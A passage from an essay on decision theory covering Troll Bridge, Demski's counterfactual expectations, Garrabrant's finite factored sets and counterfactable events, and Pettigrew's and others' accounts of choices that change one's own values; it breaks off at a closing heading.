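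Erasing an agent's knowledge that it maximises utility does sometimes make a difference. Leong imagines a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, followed by a second choice. An agent that took one box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that took both chooses between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten that it maximises utility cannot predict its second choice, so neither first choice has a single payoff. Leong proposes choosing a policy for all the decisions at once, and the best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million. Leong describes the scheme as informal and leaves open how to decide in general what to erase.

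### Troll Bridge

In the original version of *Troll Bridge*, the troll punishes bad logic instead of accidents. Demski credits the result to Sam Eisenstat. The payoffs are:

```
universe():
    if agent() = "cross":
        if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent:  return -10
        otherwise:                            return 10
    otherwise:  return 0
```

An agent that takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove handles the two notes correctly, but it refuses to cross the bridge:

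1. Suppose that arithmetic proves "if I cross, I get −10", and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if arithmetic also proves a better payoff for crossing.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross. It can also retrace the agent's search and prove that it does. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
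5. This means that if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof, sees that staying pays 0, and stays.

An agent that acts only on proofs has some justification for not crossing the bridge, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But that should leave it unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode, reasoning as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

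That defence doesn't apply to an agent that weighs risks. Demski considers one that gives probability zero to anything it can refute, crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, and otherwise takes the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because that probability was zero. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the argument from Löb's theorem still applies, and the agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would stay even if an explosion had a utility of −0.000001, when a one-in-a-million chance of crossing safely would justify the risk.

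Exploration doesn't help either if the troll also punishes accidental crossings. Demski reports that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. Taylor conceded that nonrealism has the same problem if it relies on the chicken rule. Whether the robot with policy-dependent code would cross depends on which other program it imagines running.

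The independence requirement does not rule out this argument, because the agent's values stay the same throughout. But the mistake resembles inferring odd values from taking the five. The agent supposes an act, concludes that only a defective reasoner would perform it, and counts the defect against the act.

One reader thought it was sane to reason that if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is safe, and so must have proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied that a chess player who considers an unusual move should not assume that she must be mad to play it and will play badly afterwards. The move might look mad only because she always avoids it, and she has to work out where it leads before she can call it mad.

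### Demski's way across

Demski responds in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* by giving the agent a separate set of counterfactual expectations, which it does not compute from its conditional ones. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Suppose also, as in the argument, that it had a proof that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing would fall, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, and it would still cross. Its crossing would therefore not show that arithmetic was inconsistent, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument fails at this step, and the agent never gets the proof. Its conditional expectation for crossing then also stays at 10, so the two kinds of expectation differ only under the false supposition that the agent has the proof.

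The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations would differ. Demski answers that the troll would then punish everyone who does not reason like an evidential agent. Since evidential agents don't cross, nobody could cross safely, and staying would no longer be a mistake.

According to Demski, any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept and that together are sure to lose it money. Demski therefore wants the two expectations to agree in real situations. The constraints on counterfactuals must be strong enough to make the two expectations agree as the agent learns, but not so strong that a proof about crossing automatically changes what the agent expects from crossing. Demski has not yet found constraints that meet both conditions.

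An agent that knows its own values can meet both this demand and the independence requirement, but the agent with uncertain values may not be able to. It values the five at 10 if it conditions on choosing it, but at 5.05 if it keeps the original probabilities for its values. If Demski's Dutch book also works against this agent, it must either give up the independence requirement or accept bets that are sure to lose.

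## Orthogonality and counterfactability in finite factored sets

An agent might take the five because it prefers less money, because it acts against its preference, or because it would take the five whatever it prefers. Conditioning on "I take the five" weighs these reasons by their probabilities, while intervening on the act ignores them. In Scott Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, both methods replace "I take the five" with a more specific supposition.

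Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, offers the theory as an alternative to causal graphs. Drawing a causal graph requires choosing its variables first, and Pearl's methods for inferring causes from data work badly when some variables are functions of others. Decision problems contain many such variables. For example, an agent's values and decision rule together determine its act, which may always match the act of a copy.

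### Eight possible agents

A partition divides a set into parts so that each member is in exactly one part. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Garrabrant suggests reading a partition as a question whose possible answers are the parts. A factorization is a list of questions, each with more than one possible answer, such that every way of answering them all picks out exactly one member of the set. Garrabrant calls these questions factors. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

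Suppose we know neither what an agent prefers nor how it turns its preference into an act. One factor is its preference, for more money or for less. The other is its rule: follow the preference, reverse it, always take the five, or always take the ten. There are 2 × 4 = 8 possibilities. The factors must be probabilistically independent, so we get the probability of each possibility by multiplying:

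| Rule | Prefers more money (0.99) | Prefers less money (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the preference (0.97) | Takes the ten: 0.9603 | Takes the five: 0.0097 |
| Reverse the preference (0.01) | Takes the five: 0.0099 | Takes the ten: 0.0001 |
| Always 5 (0.01) | Takes the five: 0.0099 | Takes the five: 0.0001 |
| Always 10 (0.01) | Takes the ten: 0.0099 | Takes the ten: 0.0001 |

The act is not a factor, since we can work it out from the other two answers.

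### History, orthogonality and order in time

The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine its answer. The history of "what does the agent prefer?" contains only the preference factor. The history of "which note does the agent take?" contains both factors, because neither alone determines the act.

Every question has a smallest set of factors that settles it. Suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, each settle a question, and that two possibilities *s* and *t* agree on every factor that C and D share. Because every combination of the factors' values exists, some third possibility agrees with *s* on the factors in C and with *t* on all the others. It has the same answer as *s* because C settles the question, and the same answer as *t* because it agrees with *t* on every factor in D. So *s* and *t* have the same answer, which means the factors that C and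 D share are enough to settle the question.

Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. The histories of the act and the preference share a factor, so the two are not orthogonal. One question is no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. The preference comes strictly before the act, because the act's history contains the rule as well as the preference.

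This order need not match clock time. Garrabrant hopes it will help resolve a loop in decision-making, in which an agent's forecast of the effects guides the choice that produces them. A less detailed version of a question is never later than the full version, so if the forecast is a less detailed version of the effects, it can come before the choice, and the choice can come before the effects.

As in the earlier example of two coins, questions that share a factor can still be probabilistically independent. But that independence depends on the exact probabilities, and a slight bias in the second coin would make the questions dependent. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every assignment of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also holds when we condition both orthogonality and independence on the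 answer to a third question.

### Where the factors come from

The same eight possibilities can be factored in other ways. Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorizations of a set with eight members. One of them uses a two-answer question, "which note does the agent take?", and a four-answer question, "what does it prefer, and does its rule depend on its preference?" Every pair of answers again picks out one possibility. In this factorization, the act is a factor and is orthogonal to the preference.

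The probabilities in the table rule this version out because it would make the act independent of the preference. In the table, 98% of the agents that prefer less money take the five, compared with 2% of those that prefer more. An agent therefore cannot make its choice orthogonal to its values just by describing the situation differently.

Data can sometimes reveal the order as well. Garrabrant, in *Finite Factored Sets*, a set of slides, proves a result about two yes-or-no questions and a third that asks whether their answers match. Apply it to agents that either follow or reverse their preference, with no fixed rules. Suppose an observer finds that whether an agent takes the note it prefers is independent of what it prefers, and assumes that this is no coincidence. She can then argue as follows:

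1. The preference and the match are orthogonal, so their histories share no factor.
2. The act and the match together settle the preference, so every factor in the preference's history is in one of their histories. By step 1, it must be in the act's. The preference is therefore no later than the act.
3. If the preference and the act had the same history, the match, which they settle together, would have no factors outside it. By step 1, the match would then have no factors at all, so it would always have the same answer.
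4. The match varies, so the preference comes strictly before the act.

Pearl's method asks only whether the preference and the act are independent. They are not, and that alone does not show which comes first.

### Counterfactable events

The preference and the rule are orthogonal until we learn that the agent took the five. If we then learn that it follows its preference, we can conclude that it prefers less money, and if we learn that it reverses its preference, we can conclude that it prefers more.

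Garrabrant captures this with a conditional history. The history of a question given an event is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, among the possibilities where the event holds, these factors determine the answer to the question. Second, if we take these factors' answers from one such possibility and the remaining answers from another, the event still holds. The preference alone fails the second condition when the event is "takes the five". Combining "prefers more" from an agent that reverses its preference with "follow" from an agent that prefers less gives an agent that takes the ten. So given "takes the five", the histories of the preference and the rule each contain both factors.

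An event is counterfactable, relative to what the agent cares about, if the factors behind it provide no further information about what the agent cares about once the event is given. Formally, let *W* be a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. The event *E* is counterfactable relative to *W* if every question that is no later than "does *E* hold?" is orthogonal to *W* given *E*.

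Suppose the agent cares about how much it values the note it gets. As before, an agent that prefers more money values the five at 5 and the ten at 10, and an agent that prefers less values them the other way round. "Takes the five" is then not counterfactable, because even once we know that the agent takes the five, whether the note is worth 5 or 10 to it still depends on its preference.

"The rule is always 5" is counterfactable whatever the agent prefers, because its history contains only the rule, and the rule adds no information once the event is given. The event is also orthogonal to the preference, and it is the only event within "takes the five" that is. An event orthogonal to the preference must include both preferences under a given rule or neither, and "always 5" is the only rule under which the agent takes the five with either preference.

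"Takes the five" would be counterfactable if the agent cared only about how many dollars it got, because any agent that takes the five gets five dollars. An agent that knows its utility function and is paid in cash can therefore suppose that it takes the five without specifying why. It needs a more specific supposition if it is unsure of its values, or if something else it cares about responds to those values, as Demski's hunter does.

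The 2021 paper applies the idea to whole questions. A question is counterfactable in the strict sense if its answer reveals the answer to every factor in its history. "What is the rule?" is counterfactable in this sense, but "which note does the agent take?" is not. Garrabrant developed the version for single events in a post dated 7 November 2022 in GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* list of writing on the subject. Eight months earlier, another writer on the list had asked what finite factored sets' equivalent of Pearl's do-operator would be.

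### Imposing an event

To impose a counterfactable event on the actual situation, we take any possibility in which the event holds and copy that possibility's answers for the factors in the event's history. All other factors keep their actual answers. Suppose the agent in fact prefers more money and follows its preference. If we impose "always 5", we replace "follow" with "always 5" and leave the preference unchanged. The agent then takes a note that it values at 5.

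The result does not depend on which possibility we copy from. Two copies can differ only in the factors that make up the event's history. Once the event holds, those factors carry no further information about what the agent cares about, so the differences don't matter. To impose "takes the five" in the same way, we would have to copy both factors. The supposition does not determine whether we copy them from an agent that reverses a preference for more money, which values the five at 5, or from one that follows a preference for less, which values it at 10.

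The agent takes the five with probability 0.0099 + 0.0099 + 0.0097 + 0.0001 = 0.0296, and it takes the five and prefers less money with probability 0.0098. Conditioning on "takes the five" therefore raises the probability that it prefers less money from 1% to about 33%, while imposing "always 5" leaves it at 1%.

| How the agent supposes the act | Chance that it prefers less money, if it takes the five | Value of the five | Value of the ten |
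|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 33% | 6.66 | 10.00 |
| Imposing "always 5" or "always 10" | 1% | 5.05 | 9.95 |

The ten has the higher expected utility either way. As before, though, the more reliably the agent acts on its preference, the closer the two notes' expected utilities are under conditioning.

### Two ways to narrow a supposition

When an event is not counterfactable, Garrabrant proposes that we impose a narrower, counterfactable one instead. We could always do this trivially by specifying a single possibility in full, so he also requires the narrower event to be no later than the original, which means it uses only factors already in the original's history.

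He compares such events to an image whose resolution is too low for its monitor, so there is no single best way to fill the screen. "I take the five" lacks detail in the same way, because it merges four possibilities with different values and rules. Someone may know what would follow from each of two actions and still be confused about what would follow if she did one or the other.

Evidential conditioning restores the detail at random. It divides the event by the answers to the factors in its history, picks one part with the probability that part has given the event, and imposes it. For "takes the five", each part is a single possibility:

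| Narrower event | Chance of imposing it |
|---|---|
| Prefers more and reverses its preference | 33.4% |
| Prefers more and always takes the five | 33.4% |
| Prefers less and follows its preference | 32.8% |
| Prefers less and always takes the five | 0.3% |

On average, this gives the same probabilities as conditioning on "takes the five". Garrabrant grants that evidential decision theorists don't normally talk about changing an actual situation. But his version keeps the answer to every question orthogonal to the event the same. If we added a third factor, such as whether it is raining, and it was in fact raining, it would still be raining in the imagined case.

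Causal decision theory restores the detail by a fixed rule, though it needs a graph. Garrabrant turns a graph into a factored set by giving each node a factor, with one answer for each way the node could respond to its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. In the graph "preference → act", the preference has no parents, so its factor's answers are just the two preferences. The act could respond to these in four ways, which are the four rules. Setting the act to "five" means imposing the rule "always 5", which ignores the preference. The imagined agent therefore acts without a motive, like Schwarz's walker at the cliff edge.

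### When the two theories agree

If every option is a counterfactable event, evidential decision theory recommends the same choice as a theory on which the agent simply imposes each option. Causal decision theory also recommends that choice, provided that it applies to the options. In the choice of rule, for example, the rule and the preference are independent factors, so learning that the rule is "always 5" gives no information about the preference. Conditioning on this event and imposing it therefore yield the same probabilities, and the five is worth 5.05 by both methods.

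An agent choosing among the four rules would get these values from either theory:

| Rule | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Follow the preference | 10 |
| Always 10 | 9.95 |
| Always 5 | 5.05 |
| Reverse the preference | 5 |

The best rule makes the agent's choice depend on its values, so the agent can use what it might learn about them. Comparing single acts while holding uncertain values at their original probabilities has the weakness of ignoring this information. But the agent can follow the best rule only if the part of it that acts has access to its preference.

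Garrabrant stresses how strong the condition is. Once the options are counterfactable, he writes, "decision theory is over-determined". But "I take one box" is usually not counterfactable, so the dispute about Newcomb's problem remains, now over which narrower event the agent should impose.

### What Garrabrant leaves open

Garrabrant thinks evidential and causal decision theory both choose the wrong narrower event, but he has no general method for choosing the right one. He expects the right event to depend on how the agent reaches its decision.

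His example is a prisoner's dilemma against someone with a similar psychology. Part of the agent's reasoning also takes place in the other player, and part is its own. We can model this with two factors. One is a shared calculation that returns "cooperate" or "defect", which the other player always obeys. The other is a private habit, which is to carry out the calculation, to cooperate regardless or to defect regardless. "I cooperate" has both factors in its history, and we can narrow it in at least two ways:

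- "The calculation returns 'cooperate' and I carry it out." The other player then cooperates too. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 2, and the matching supposition for defecting is worth 1.
- "I cooperate whatever the calculation returns." The other player still cooperates with the original probability *p*. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1.

The first supposition leads to functional decision theory's advice, and the second to causal decision theory's. Neither supposition changes the agent's values, so the independence requirement cannot distinguish between them, although it did pick out "always 5" for the two notes.

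The theory does make exact copies easier to handle. Garrabrant tells Filan that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. If two programs return the same output in every possibility, their outputs are the same partition, so we cannot suppose a change in one without changing the other. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Garrabrant would place a single variable, representing what the agent does, before both the filling of the box and the choice. Whoever describes the problem must still decide which possibilities to include, which determines whether the two programs' outputs can ever differ.

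All eight possibilities are consistent, so nothing here is counterlogical. Imposing "always 5" selects an agent with the same values but a different rule, which is one of the other agents Schwarz would have us suppose ourselves to be. That agent runs a different program from one that follows its preference, so imposing the rule does not tell us what would have followed if the original program had returned "five". As with an intervention on a graph, an agent that knows its own program can still make this supposition, but it must keep the possibilities it has ruled out in its model.

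Garrabrant had hoped to infer causal order among logical facts from the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to them, and considers factored sets better suited to this than graphs, but still far from ready. One obstacle arises with four equally likely possibilities, such as the results of flipping two fair coins. The first result is independent of the second, and also of whether the two match. If we treat both independences as orthogonality, the theory implies that the first result is orthogonal to the second result and the match taken together. But those two facts determine the first result. Garrabrant expects such evenly split probabilities to occur often in logical induction.

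### Histories that take in the whole past

A reader of Garrabrant's post objected that real events have enormous histories. Light crosses the Earth so quickly that almost everything that has happened here could have affected any later event. A counterfactable event might therefore have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some time. The reader gave the example of a snowstorm in Vermont last night. We want to suppose that the storm happened while holding fixed the previous day's weather, which did not produce one, but this supposition makes less sense the more closely we examine it.

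Garrabrant's slides use the Game of Life to show how fast histories can grow. A cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the cells' starting states. The history of a cell's state after *t* steps consists of the starting states of (2*t* + 1)² cells, which is 9 cells after one step, 441 after ten and 40,401 after a hundred. The states of two cells after *t* steps are orthogonal only if the cells are more than 2*t* rows or columns apart.

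Garrabrant gave three replies. First, an agent can ask what is counterfactable given certain facts. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players can condition on everything that happened before they entered their separate cells, which leaves much smaller histories. Second, an agent can reason with a simplified model of the world that omits most details. Third, counterfactability can come in degrees. We can add detail to a supposition until the factors behind it provide almost no further information about what we care about.

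These replies make the idea more practical, but they also make the answer depend on what we take as given and how much detail we include. In the example of the notes, conditioning on the agent's preference would remove the problem, but conditioning on its having followed its preference would bring back the inference that an agent who takes the five has unusual values.

Garrabrant warns that the post is speculative and that he will probably regret some of its definitions. The post covers only agents that make no observations. Such an agent chooses a complete policy in advance, as updateless decision theory recommends, and Garrabrant concedes that this is already too much computation for any real agent.

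The 2021 paper explains why observations are difficult to add. Garrabrant says that an agent observes an event if two conditions hold. Its choice must be orthogonal to whether the event occurs, and if the event does not occur, its choice must be orthogonal to everything it cares about. The agent can then safely assume that the event has occurred. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes fails the first condition because the contents depend on what the agent would choose. MacAskill's bomb also fails it, even though the agent can see the bomb. Counterfactual mugging fails the second condition. In this case, a predictor tosses a coin. On one result, it asks the agent for money. On the other, it pays the agent only if it predicts that the agent would have handed the money over.

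Garrabrant also suggests treating orthogonality as an assumption an agent makes in order to decide. An agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its choice has no effect on what would have happened after tails, even if this is only roughly true. An agent could similarly adopt the independence requirement as a simplification, knowing it to be false of its actual choice.

### Later work on factored sets

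Since 2022, published work on the theory has concentrated on its mathematics. In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) restate the theory in terms of random variables and call orthogonality "structural independence". They show that when some variables are functions of others, there is in general no causal graph whose structure matches all the facts about independence. The two notes provide an example. Suppose a thief sometimes steals part of the money after the agent has taken it. Once we know the agent's preference and rule, we can work out its act, so learning the act adds nothing to what we know about how much money the agent ends up with. But the graph needs an arrow from the act to the money, which implies that the act is still informative.

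Their way of turning a graph into a factored set is more fine-grained than the one in Garrabrant's post. It replaces the single factor for the rule with two, one for what the agent would take if it preferred more money and one for what it would take if it preferred less. These two factors must be independent. If the agent takes the note it prefers 98% of the time in both cases, as in the eight-possibility table, the probability of "always 5" is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 instead of 0.01. Both versions give the same probability of taking each note for each preference, so we can't tell which is right by watching agents choose. For these notes the difference doesn't matter, because imposing "always 5" has the same result in both.

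Other work extends the theory to infinite sets, where a question may have no smallest set of factors that settles it. Filan and Garrabrant discuss an infinite string of zeros and ones, with one factor per digit. To find out whether the string contains only finitely many ones, we can ignore any finite number of digits at the start, but not every digit. In *Countably Factored Spaces* (2021), the LessWrong writer Diffractor generalises the theory to countably many factors under some restrictions, and reports that Filan had separately extended Garrabrant's results to countable sets with finitely many factors. Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) defines histories for arbitrary families of independent variables and proves a version of the main theorem for them.

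Garrabrant and colleagues mention agents only as a possible application. They think a theory of causes that works across levels of detail might help describe systems whose actions depend on their own model of the consequences. They do not address which narrower event such a system should suppose when it considers an act.

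## Choosing one's own values: which utility function does the judging

In Garrabrant's theory, the agent's preference for one note over the other comes before its act. Other choices determine what the agent will want afterwards. A person who takes up a vocation or becomes a parent often comes to care about different things, and a program that can edit its own code could replace its utility function. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) starts from his own struggle, over more than a decade, to decide whether to adopt a child. Adopting would leave him less time for his friends, which he would dislike now, but he has seen other people come to prefer time with their children after becoming parents.

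A choice can change the agent's later values. "If I became a parent, I would care less about evenings with friends" may be true, whereas "If I took the five, five dollars would be worth more to me" was a mistake about the notes. Intervening on the choice does not remove the effect of parenthood, because the choice itself causes the change in values. The agent should therefore let its later values vary when it imagines each option, and keep only the function that scores the options fixed.

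Let J be the function used to judge the options, replacing U in the formula for expected utility, and let U*ₐ* be the function that option *a* installs. Independence now requires that J be the same function for every option and that it not be the one the option installs. The second condition is needed because we could define a single function that gives each outcome of option *a* whatever number U*ₐ* gives it. Each option would then still be judged by the function it installs.

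### Two jobs

Pettigrew imagines a woman called Aneri who must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. Police work leaves almost no room for self-direction, so it would frustrate her as she is now. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity much more. In Pettigrew's version, the conservation job leaves her values as they are. Suppose instead that it changes them a little too, and that the jobs have these utilities:

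| | By her present values | By the values the job installs |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 4 | 10 |
| Conservation | 7 | 8 |

Her present values favour conservation and the installed values favour the police. She could also mix the two columns, giving the installed values a weight *w* and her present values the rest. The police job then scores 4(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 4 + 6*w*, and conservation scores 7(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 7 + *w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.6, and above that she should join the police.

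Only the two numbers in the column of present values come from the same utility function. The 10 and the 8 come from different functions, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit. If we halve every number in the police officer's function, the 10 becomes a 5 and the installed values favour conservation. If we double the numbers in both installed functions, the mixture's preferred option changes at a weight of about 0.43 instead of 0.6. The example therefore assumes that Aneri's present function and the two installed functions use the same unit, and that the two installed functions also share a zero.

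Pettigrew considers several ways to put different selves' utilities on a common scale. The simplest, the Zero-One Rule, assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. This makes the numbers comparable, but it treats a self that hardly cares what happens like one that cares intensely.

### Judging by present values

If Aneri judges by the values she has when she chooses, she meets the independence requirement exactly and needs no common scale. The same policy keeps a program that maximizes money from rewriting itself to prefer five dollars to ten, because the rewritten program would take the five, which has a utility of only 5 under the original program's values.

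One objection to judging by the agent's current utility function is that it ignores what the agent will enjoy later. Oxford University Press's blog gives the example of a one-year pass to Disney World that becomes valid when the buyer turns 80. Someone who loves Disney World now would pay a high price for it, though he will probably get little from it at 80.

This objection describes what the buyer values now too narrowly. Pettigrew gives an example in which he prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and on Monday a friend offers to bring him one of them on Friday. He should ask for the chocolate, because he values the pleasure of eating on both days and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because he was judging a future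 meal by a present taste he would no longer have.

Other changes affect more than taste. Fernando's pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and if he accepts, he cannot reverse the decision. He would like to accept, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. His goal itself will change, not just his means of achieving it. By his present values, he should accept, but Pettigrew worries that ignoring one's other selves leads to "a certain sort of parochialism or conservatism".

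The view also implies opposite advice for Fernando at different ages. If he could pay to undo the commitment, he would pay one fee now to bind himself and another at retirement to release himself, and the money would go where it would have gone if he had paid neither. Pettigrew argues that being open to such losses does not make someone irrational. That seems right for Fernando, since each fee buys something he wants at the time.

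### Judging by the values one will have

The later self will live with the outcome, which is a reason to let the later self's values decide. Pettigrew examines a version of this view in which an agent judges each moment of her future by how well it satisfies the values she will have at that moment. He calls it "admirably democratic" but finds that it makes changing one's values too easy. In his version of Aneri's choice, police work would suit her new values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones, yet the view still requires her to join the police. Someone who would take on any values that were easier to satisfy hardly seems to value anything now. A program that evaluated outcomes this way would rewrite its utility function to give every outcome the highest possible number.

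The moment-by-moment version also undervalues long projects. Pettigrew describes Chinara, who is considering writing a novel. While she works on it, she will care a great deal about having finished one and very little about writing. Once she finishes, she will stop caring. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so the project is worthless on this view. Yet she would spend every day working towards something she values, and Pettigrew thinks this must be at least rationally permissible.

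An agent that judges each option by the values that option would give it can also end up approving of every option, or of none. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there is no risk. By her present values she should clearly wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably bond with that child and value having it above having any other. She would presumably bond with the later child too, so she will be glad whichever she does. Cheragh, by contrast, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she had not bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had.

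Deborah is in a similar position to the agent who conditioned on each note and found that both were worth 10. Neither gets any guidance, because every option comes with values that favour it. Deborah's act would change her values, though, whereas the agent's act was only evidence about what the agent already valued.

The same problem arises when someone else influences the choice. A nudge is a small change in how options are presented that leads people towards one of them, and one test of its legitimacy is whether the people it affects approve of it. But as Pettigrew notes in *Nudging for changing selves*, a person whose values change because of a nudge may approve of it only because their values changed.

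### Averaging over one's selves

In his own answer, Pettigrew distinguishes a person's local utilities, which record what she values at one time, from her decision-making utilities, which she should use to choose. He takes the decision-making utilities to be a weighted average of the local utilities of her past, present and future selves. In a project description published by the University of Bristol, he compares this averaging to pooling climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels.

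The argument for including other selves is close to a moral one. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew treats his selves as a collective he decides for. His decisions affect his future selves, so he should take their values into account, though he may be allowed to give his own slightly more weight. His past selves may also have a claim if they made sacrifices that put him where he is.

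Counting a person's past values can change which choice is best. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she no longer does and is now committed to physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. Suppose that she now values the band at 2 and physics at 8, and that her earlier self valued them at 10 and 1. If her earlier values get more than 40% of the total weight, she should join the band. Many people would find that hard to accept, which suggests that past values should count for less.

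Pettigrew grants that averaging is unnecessary if utilities merely summarise preferences, because a person's present utilities then already include whatever concern she has for her other selves. But he thinks people first value things and then form preferences on that basis, which leaves open how much their other selves should count.

The average only partly meets the independence requirement. For each outcome, it includes the selves that the agent would have in that outcome, so the police officer's values help to score the police job but not the conservation job. With equal weights on present and installed values, conservation wins by 7.5 to 7. To meet the requirement fully, Aneri would have to score both jobs with the same three sets of values. Suppose conservation scores 3 on the police officer's values and the police job scores 5 on the conservation officer's values. With equal weights,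 the police job then scores (4 + 10 + 5)/3, or about 6.3, and conservation scores (7 + 3 + 8)/3 = 6. The police job now wins, partly because the scores include the values of a self that will never exist.

### An economic model of chosen values

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, build a model in which people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Each worldview comes with a utility function. In every period the agent picks a worldview for the next one, knowing that she will then take whichever action that worldview ranks highest. She values a future period at

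(1 − λ) × (the action's utility by the adopted worldview) + λ × (the action's utility by her current worldview),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the less flexible her mindset is. She adds up these values over all future periods, discounting later ones. For a single period, this is the mixture from Aneri's choice with λ as the weight on present values, so she joins the police if λ is below 0.4.

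The weight λ keeps the agent from picking whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Suppose Aneri could also adopt a worldview by which staring at a wall is worth 100, though it is worth 0 by her present one. The wall scores 100(1 − λ) and conservation scores 8 − λ, so she chooses conservation only if λ is above about 0.93. For any λ below 1, she would choose the wall if the new worldview made it worth enough. Bernheim and colleagues prove that an agent with a high enough λ will keep her worldview, provided that the action it favours is worth less by every other worldview.

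Without that proviso, a high λ only slows the change. Take two worldviews that the agent can blend, and suppose that one of them gets more utility from every action:

| | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Present worldview | 6 | 2 |
| Easily pleased worldview | 8 | 10 |

If Aneri adopted the second worldview completely, she would join the police, which is a bad choice by her present worldview. But she will still choose conservation as long as her present worldview makes up at least a third of the blend. A partial change therefore makes her happier without leading to a worse choice by her present values. After that change, the next one looks less bad to her than it did before. With λ at 0.5 and each period counting nine-tenths as much as the one before, the model's formulas imply that the share of her original worldview falls from 1 to 0.78, then to 0.33, then to 0. At the last step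 she joins the police, which is worth 2 by her original worldview, compared with 6 for conservation.

Aneri foresees all this. For every λ between 0 and 1, the agent ends up with the easily pleased worldview, and a higher λ can increase the number of steps but never reduce it. In an extended model, the agent can also choose how flexible her next self will be. If she moves to a blend that firmly favours her old action, she makes her next self as inflexible as possible, which slows the change.

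### Where ordinary rational choice may give out

All of these methods assume that Aneri knows what the jobs would be worth to her future selves. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices nobody can know this in advance. She calls an experience transformative if one can learn what it is like only by having it and if it also changes one's core preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, reconstruct her argument, which for parenthood runs roughly as follows:

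1. Before becoming a parent, a person cannot know what being one will be like for her.
2. She therefore cannot work out the expected utility of becoming a parent.
3. So she cannot tell whether she prefers it to a life without children.
4. So she cannot use decision theory to deliberate about it.

Paul thinks statistics about other parents are too coarse to fill the gap, because they don't show how a particular person will find parenthood. She also wants the choice to be authentic, which for her means that the person has imagined the outcomes from the inside. But in a passage Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul allows that the decision to have a child can be rational. She rejects only the method of imagining what having the child would be like and assigning values on that basis.

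Paul suggests that people ask instead how much they value discovering a new experience and the new self that comes with it. They can answer this with their present values, so her proposal meets the independence requirement. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that it is hard to reconcile with her demand for authenticity, since a person can want to find out what parenthood is like without being able to imagine it.

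The first step of the argument is open to doubt. Strohmaier and Messerli report Dougherty and colleagues' view that we can learn from other people's testimony how good an experience is without learning how it feels. They also cite a study by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for other experiences. If so, Aneri's 10 and 8 may be no worse than the estimates people use every day. But even with perfect estimates, she would not know whether to follow the 7 or the 10, so settling Paul's dispute about knowledge would not settle which utility function should judge the choice.

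*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) takes up that second difficulty. Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She calls a big decision "opting" when someone knowingly makes an irreversible choice that will transform him, and the option he turned down continues to haunt him. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He finally had a child, became boring and was happy. He was now content with preferences that he had not wanted to have before. She answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

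Even if she is right that the theory stops here, people still have to choose. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions* presents simpler strategies from Shahar Hechtlinger's research, such as imagining one's ideal self, considering future regret and taking small steps. These are sensible habits, but they don't avoid the question of who judges. Someone who considers future regret consults the installed values, which would not help Deborah or Cheragh. Small steps are easier to reverse, but Aneri also reached the easily pleased worldview by small steps, and she approved of each one when she took it.

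### Who chooses the judge?

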